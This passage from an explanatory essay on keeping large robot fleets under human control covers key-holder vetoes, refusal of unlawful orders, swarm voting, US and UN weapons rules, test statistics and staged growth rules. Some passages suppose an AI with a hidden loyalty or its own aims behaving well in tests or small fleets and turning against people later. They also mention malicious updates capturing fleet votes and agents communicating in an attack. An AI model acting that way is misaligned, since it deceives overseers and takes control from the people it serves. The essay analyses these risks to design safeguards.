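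Minuteman crews also split authority, and one launch centre can veto another. Five underground centres control a squadron of 50 missiles, and crews in two of them have to turn their keys for an immediate launch. If only one centre votes to launch, a timer starts, and any other centre can cancel the launch before time runs out. If nobody cancels, the missiles launch, so a single surviving crew can still retaliate. Designers of a robot fleet could reverse that default, so that the robots would not attack if the other key holders didn't respond.

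None of these locks restrains the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anybody else's consent. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, later said that in 1974 he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, an improvised safeguard that depended on officers being able to hesitate.

Robots are harder to lock than warheads because they work every day. Three officials can't approve every parcel delivery, so the three-key rule would have to apply only to rare and serious acts, such as loading ammunition, installing a new AI model or leaving a permitted district.

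### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Designers could also train the robots to refuse unlawful orders. Many countries expect soldiers to disobey a plainly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes the same for software and warns of "AI henchmen" that would commit any crime their owner wanted. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic gives the order. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every model it trains for specialised uses.

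An order to shoot prisoners is an easy case, but in a coup the two sides often dispute the law itself. In September 1993 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, dissolved parliament. The Constitutional Court found that he had violated the constitution, and parliament declared the vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, acting president. For two weeks, both men claimed to command the same army, until troops loyal to Yeltsin shelled the parliament building with tanks. A robot trained to obey the lawful president would have had to choose between them.

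Somebody has to interpret the law for the robots. If the manufacturer does it, a company gains power over a national army. Lawyers at the defence ministry know the subject but work for the commander. Courts are more independent, but a court that takes a day to rule is little use against an order that robots can carry out in minutes. When an order's legality is in doubt, the robots could stand still until a judge rules. That would prevent most harm in a coup, but in a war an enemy might exploit the rule by creating legal doubt.

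It would be safer if a robot that refused an order did nothing more than stand down. A robot trained to defend the constitution by force would have to decide who was breaking it, and since copies of a model tend to make the same decisions, one mistake could put 10,000 robots on the wrong side.

Testers could stage thousands of mock coups before an army bought the model. But a model with a secret loyalty might refuse everyone in the tests and later obey the one person it was built to serve. A leader who controlled the update channel could also install a model that never refuses. The three-key rule would therefore have to cover updates as well as orders.

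### Swarms that expel their own members

Robots could take over part of the key holders' work by voting on which machines belong to the fleet. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, using small wheeled robots, mostly in simulation. The robots drove around a floor and estimated the share of white tiles, which was actually 25%. They kept their records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that each robot stores and no single robot can alter. About every eight minutes, each voting robot listed the members it suspected of false reports, and the swarm expelled any robot that appeared on at least half the lists.

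Some robots were hostile. The crude ones always reported 0% white tiles, while the subtle ones reported 9 percentage points below the swarm's average, just within the 10-point limit of an earlier detection method. Hostile robots that could vote voted against honest ones. The researchers compared letting newcomers vote after one valid estimate with letting them vote after ten.

In the hardest test, 12 honest robots faced waves of hostile newcomers, and two more hostile robots arrived each time the swarm expelled a robot. With the short wait before newcomers could vote, hostile robots expelled the honest ones and at times made up the entire swarm. These expulsions could also stall the ledger and stop further votes. With the longer wait, the hostile share reached as much as 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when the researchers sent no more hostile robots. The swarm recovered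 because most of the newcomers could not yet vote.

The voting also expelled honest robots, especially when the attackers were subtle. The white tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot could get an unusual estimate just by driving over the wrong part of the floor. Each simulated setting was run only ten times, and the physical test ran each setting once, with eight robots. The physical swarms shrank in roughly the same way as the simulated ones.

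A waiting period protects the vote against new robots but not against the corruption of existing ones. In the imaginary fleet, a malicious update that reached 5,000 robots would give the attacker half of the votes at once, because those robots would already have the right to vote. The vote works best when the robots have different owners and run different software.

Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote on members but not on the voting rules. They suggest that future swarms could also change the rules if a larger majority agreed and a human supervisor had a fixed period in which to reject the change. A compulsory delay would also be useful when humans hold the keys, because it would give others time to react if a set were stolen. Letting robots rewrite the rules seems unwise for an armed fleet, because a supervisor who missed the deadline could lose the authority to stop it.

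### The American rules

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although The Independent (Uganda) describes Pentagon rules as permitting attacks only with human approval.

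In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes any new text harder to apply.

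A separate document on how American forces choose targets, revised in April 2026, goes further and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official described current practice and the passage concerns the future.

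The Pentagon also wants to put its robots under one organisation. On September 30, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered a plan to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) gives slow procurement as the reason. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had since set near-term deadlines.

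The president can create the command without a new law but has to notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate has to confirm its commander, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate therefore has a say over who commands the robots, but not over later orders. A single command makes it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. It also moves towards the concentration of control that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, though the planned office would leave most spending with the army, navy and air force.

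### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies the controller can try to keep a veto through its contract. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models to spy on American citizens or to program autonomous weapons to kill without human involvement. The Independent (Uganda) reported that the White House refused to accept these limits, although they matched existing government policy. On February 28, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. By October 1, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, C4ISRNET reported.

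The government reasonably argues that voters elect a president and Congress, not an AI company, to decide how the country defends itself. A supplier that could switch off a weapon over a contract dispute would have that power without public oversight. Anthropic argues that a limit matching current policy barely restricts the government today and would matter only if the policy changed. Whichever side is right, a contractual limit is a weak safeguard because the army can buy a controller from another company, whereas a law would bind every supplier.

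### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International law could limit the commanders themselves. The member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of the year.

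Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed such negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that any one of the convention's 128 members can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did for the ban on anti-personnel mines, but the main builders of autonomous weapons might not join.

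The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts all others, A News reports. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply to a fleet, since tests of one robot may not reveal what thousands do together. Even a strong protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might not apply to a leader who turned robots on his own people. The convention covers wars between states and, since a 2001 amendment, civil wars, but it excludes riots and other internal disturbances, and a government would probably describe resistance to a coup as one of these.

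## Can small fleets teach us enough before large ones are built?

An operator who doesn't know how 10,000 robots will behave could start with 100, correct whatever goes wrong, and buy more only when the small fleet works well. This protects people only if the faults of a large fleet also appear in the small one, and appear while the design is still easy to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and costly. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

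According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time only partly fits robots. A maker can replace the software on a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots overnight, years after selling them. But if fitting a separate safety controller takes three hours per robot, the whole fleet needs 30,000 hours of work. The dilemma is therefore most serious for hardware, including the parts that protect people whatever the software does.

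Collingridge thought some control was possible. His remedies, as Genus and Stirling describe them in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, include taking small steps, keeping several options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct. He distrusted projects with large units, long lead times and high capital costs, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. Robots seem to meet his criteria better because an owner can buy them one at a time, but 10,000 robots that share a model and an update server can all fail at once, as a single large machine would.

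Genus and Stirling also note that he wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence. In a trial on public streets, the people affected would include pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

### The argument over early rules

Vermeer and colleagues see the dilemma's early stage as an opportunity. Designers can still change robots and their technical standards cheaply, but users will build habits and expectations around whatever they buy. The researchers want work to begin now on institutions that could oversee robots, as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees American aviation, rather than have governments wait for a catastrophe or even a near miss. They argue that policymakers will probably not regret having started early if AI becomes more capable and robots more common.

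The case against early rules is that they can require the wrong design. For example, a law that extended the existing emergency-stop standard to every robot might have made humanoids more dangerous, because they can fall when their power is cut. Early rules can also delay useful work, such as lifting patients, and the people who would have benefited are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. Vermeer and colleagues add that Chinese dominance of robot manufacturing is itself a security risk, so rules that weakened American makers could increase the danger they were meant to reduce.

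Much of this disagreement disappears if early rules specify results instead of components. A rule that robots must stop within ten minutes after their permission was last renewed can apply to almost any AI model, while a rule about the type of neural network could be out of date within a year. Makers would still have to include suitable hardware from the start, which avoids the expense of adding it later.

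### What a year without failure proves

A small fleet's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of N trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For large N, this is about 3/N, and a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below that. The 3,000 trials suggested earlier for automatic shutdown come from this formula.

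Suppose the imaginary fleet works for a year without any failure. That is 3.65 million robot-days, so independent failures of single robots probably occur less than once in 1.2 million robot-days. But a lost server or bad update affects every robot at once, so the year provides only 365 trials of such failures, one for each day. The upper limit on their rate is 3/365 a day, or about three a year, whether the fleet has 100 robots or a million.

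| Rate of fleet-wide failure to rule out | Time needed without one |
|---|---|
| 3 a year | 1 year |
| 1 a year | 3 years |
| 1 in 27 years | 82 years |
| 1 in 274 years | 822 years |

The last two rows are the rates calculated earlier for a fleet in which 10% or 1% of each robot's risk comes from a shared cause. An operator can't watch one fleet for 822 years. Running 100 fleets at once would provide 822 fleet-years in just over eight years, but only if the fleets failed independently. If they all ran the same software, one flaw could stop them all on the same day. With different software in each fleet, the record of one would be of little use in predicting how the others would perform.

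Updates make the problem worse. If the maker releases a new model every month and the tester restarts the count each time, 30 days without a fleet-wide failure can't rule out a rate of up to 36 such failures a year. Some of the old evidence probably still applies, but it is hard to know how much after a model has been retrained.

### How a pilot misses a threshold

A small trial can also produce an accurate result that doesn't hold for a larger fleet. Suppose a faulty robot passes its fault to each neighbour with probability 0.1. In a pilot where every robot works near four others, the branching ratio (the average number of robots to which one faulty robot passes its fault) is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so faults soon die out. If the full fleet works more closely together, so that each robot has 16 neighbours, the ratio is 1.6 and a fault can keep spreading.

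| Neighbours per robot | Branching ratio | Robots affected by one fault, on average | Chance that one fault spreads widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | none |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5 | none |
| 12 | 1.2 | no fixed limit | 34% |
| 16 | 1.6 | no fixed limit | 67% |

These figures slightly overstate the spread because they treat every neighbour as still unaffected. The average outbreak triples between four neighbours and eight, before any fault can spread widely, which gives operators a warning. An operator who went straight from four to 16 would miss it.

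Testers can still estimate the threshold from the pilot by measuring how often a fault passes between neighbours. At a probability of 0.1, the threshold is 1/0.1 = 10 neighbours per robot, where the branching ratio reaches 1. If testers see 10 transmissions in 100 contacts, the 95% range for the probability is about 0.055 to 0.17, so the threshold is between 6 and 18 neighbours. With 100 transmissions in 1,000 contacts, it is between 8 and 12, so the testers can tell that 16 is too many.

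This calculation assumes that crowding doesn't change the probability, but it might. In simulations by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, drones collided far more often in larger swarms, even when their information was equally out of date.

### Simulation

Simulations let testers stage events that are too dangerous or too rare to test with real robots. Borghoff and colleagues simulated drones and a ground vehicle, all with safety boards, in 11 versions of a coastal defence scenario and ran each version 20 times. In three versions, the vehicles were not supposed to start a mission because the sensors disagreed, the camera's confirmation came too late, or the supervisor refused. They started none in 60 runs, but with only 20 runs of each version, the true failure rate for each could still be as high as about 16%.

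The runs also exposed problems in the plan. When the intruder approached from behind, the camera never captured it, so the system never confirmed the threat. In a separate test, missions went ahead when the supervisor took up to 10 seconds to authorise them, but never when the supervisor took 20, because the evidence had expired by then. Without the test, a designer might not have noticed that a 20-second delay had the same effect as a refusal.

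Real safeguards could perform better or worse than simulated ones. In simulation, the safety boards took 100 to 190 milliseconds to react to a nearby obstacle, but most of that delay came from the simulation software. Borghoff and colleagues expect real analog circuits to react in microseconds. However, the simulated sensors worked from the intruder's true position with errors added, so the runs don't show how accurate real detectors would be. The runs also didn't test real radio links under jamming or a person deliberating under pressure.

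There is little evidence about how well such results carry over to large groups of physical robots. Zakir and colleagues, for example, used only eight robots in their physical test of expulsion votes.

### Injected faults and hired attackers

Serious faults are rare in a well-built fleet, so testers can cause them deliberately instead of waiting for them. Borghoff and colleagues interfered with the clock that a safety board uses to check whether its sensor readings are recent. When they held the clock at zero, the board rejected every command and the vehicle stayed on the ground in all ten runs. When they froze it at a plausible time, in a test of the board alone, the board failed to detect that its sensors had stopped and kept using their last readings. An attacker could use the first fault to halt a fleet and the second to disable some of its protection. A separate timer on each board would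 prevent both.

Injecting faults shows how a fleet responds to problems the testers have already thought of. In adversarial testing, skilled people try to find failures that the designers missed, as Olivier Laflamme did with Unitree's G1. A failed attack is harder to interpret than a machine that doesn't break down. The 3/N rule assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, but a real attacker chooses the method most likely to work and may have more time than the testers.

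Expanding a fleet in stages tests it under conditions that are hard to reproduce otherwise, such as real crowds and overworked supervisors. Waymo's requests for human confirmation worked in smaller outages but created a backlog in a large one. Simulated requests might have revealed that problem if testers had made enough cars send them at once. Staged growth can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but members of the public may be present when those problems occur.

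### The Flash Crash

Financial markets have repeatedly revised their safeguards after failures. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator.

At 2:32 p.m., the fund manager Waddell & Reed had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price (Mother Jones, *What Caused the Flash Crash*, 2010). It therefore sold faster when trading increased (CNNMoney, 2010).

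Such a rule can amplify its own selling. If buyers quickly resell what the program sold them, their trades add to the volume, and the program sells more. For every 100 contracts traded in one minute, it sells 9. If each of those changes hands 12 times in the next minute, that adds 108 trades, more than the original 100. The branching ratio is then 1.08, so the feedback can grow without any other trading. If each contract changes hands only twice, the ratio is 0.18 and the effect dies out. This is a simplified model of the crash, but it shows how a program that works well in a calm market could fail when traders start reselling quickly.

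During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini futures trading for five seconds, according to CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010). Selling pressure then eased and prices steadied. But a second crisis began in individual shares at 2:45 p.m., and some traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

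### How the trading halts changed

American exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole market in 1988. By 2010 a halt required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and the crash was not broad enough to trigger one. While still investigating the causes, the SEC worked with exchanges on pauses for individual shares, which began in June 2010.

The new pauses began only after a trade had taken place at an extreme price, so a mistaken trade could set one off. Regulators replaced them with a price band around each share's average over the previous five minutes, which blocks trades outside it. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes how the bands were introduced in two phases during 2013, starting with shares in the major indices. Regulators also lowered the thresholds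 for halting the whole market from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%.

The revised safeguards interfered with each other. On August 24, 2015, the E-Mini fell to its 5% limit before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Rules meant to prevent a panic delayed the opening of many shares in New York. Traders had trouble valuing funds that held those shares, and fund prices plunged, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains. The falls set off 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Delayed openings may not fully explain the volatility, because a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile. Exchanges also responded inconsistently, and later agreed to harmonise their halts, according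 to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

The lower threshold for halting the whole market had its first serious test in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered four 15-minute halts in ten days. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) sets out the New York Stock Exchange's case for making the rules permanent after years as a renewable pilot. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 share symbols stopped in time. But the futures exchange halted its trading by hand about a minute later, and about 4,400 contracts traded in between. An automatic stop for a robot fleet could have the same weakness if one part of it had to be triggered by hand.

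The exchange industry concluded that the halts had calmed the market. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which used detailed trading records, found that volatility rose just after each reopening, but that the halts seemed to help stabilise the market overall. That rise is another reason to restart a stopped fleet in small groups.

### Would a robot fleet allow a second attempt?

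People could learn from these market failures because most of the damage was financial and some of it was reversible. In March 2020, for instance, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts, but no one can undo an injury caused by a robot.

People can try again after many accidents. After the Wuhan stoppage, regulators froze new permits, and Baidu's service returned months later. An accident that killed hundreds would be far worse, but the design could still be changed. After a hijacking, the defenders could fix the vulnerability, though the attacker would also have learned from the attack.

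A successful coup is different because it could let the people who misused the fleet write the next rules. An AI with its own aims might behave well in a fleet of 100, where it could achieve little, and act against people only in a fleet of 10,000. The small fleet's good record would then be misleading, and people might be unable to correct the mistake afterwards.

Suppose designers need three serious failures to arrive at a safe system, and each failure has a probability f of being unrecoverable. Three is a plausible number, since the trading halts needed at least three rounds of correction after 2010. The chance of recovering from all three is (1 − f)³, which is 97% if f is 1% but only 51% if f is 20%. Keeping the fleet small lowers f even if the operator learns nothing from it, because 100 robots can do less damage than 10,000.

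### Rules for growth

An operator who decides after each stage whether the fleet is safe enough has a strong reason to say yes. By then, customers depend on the robots, and the factory may already have built the next thousand. A growth rule avoids some of this pressure by fixing in advance which evidence permits expansion and which incident reverses it. Regulators could demand a justification for each increase in numbers, as Vermeer and colleagues suggest for each added capability. For the imaginary fleet, the rule might look like this:

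| Robots | Tests to pass | Incident that reverses the last increase or suspends the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 stop drills without a failure; injected faults show a branching ratio below 0.5 | a robot keeps moving after its permission expires |
| 1,000 | the same tests, plus a drill in which every robot asks for help at once | one fault reaches more than 20 robots |
| 10,000 | all of these tests again, every year and after each major update | one fault stops or misdirects a tenth of the fleet |

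The numbers are illustrative, but each has a reason. Thirty drills with 100 robots give 3,000 stops, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 if robots fail independently. The drills test the shared server only 30 times, so it could still fail in up to about 10% of stops. If the branching ratio is below 0.5, it should stay below 1 even if the number of neighbours doubles. At a ratio of 0.5, fewer than one fault in 1,000 would normally reach more than 20 robots, so an outbreak of that size would suggest that the measurement was wrong or that conditions had changed.

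The rule should treat crowding separately from total numbers. Ten groups of 100 robots in ten distant warehouses are no denser than one group, but they still share an update server. An operator could also quadruple the density without adding robots by moving the fleet into a smaller building.

Automatic reversal gives staff a reason to hide incidents. Safety controllers could reduce this problem by recording every failed stop and sending the record directly to an outside inspector. Someone outside the company should also decide when the fleet may grow again. For instance, a rule written beforehand could have barred OpenAI from restarting the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack until it showed that its agents could no longer communicate.

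The pilot of the trading rules also had an expiry date, which regulators extended several times but could have let pass. A permit for 1,000 robots could similarly expire after a year, so that the operator had to produce new evidence to keep running them. Regulators would also have a regular chance to remove a rule that had locked in the wrong design.

Growth rules are hardest to maintain when rivals are racing. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to correcting a technology, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design and neglect alternatives. An army at war would probably not wait a year before expanding its fleet. But 30 ten-minute stop drills take only five hours, so an army could still run them before sending the robots to the front.
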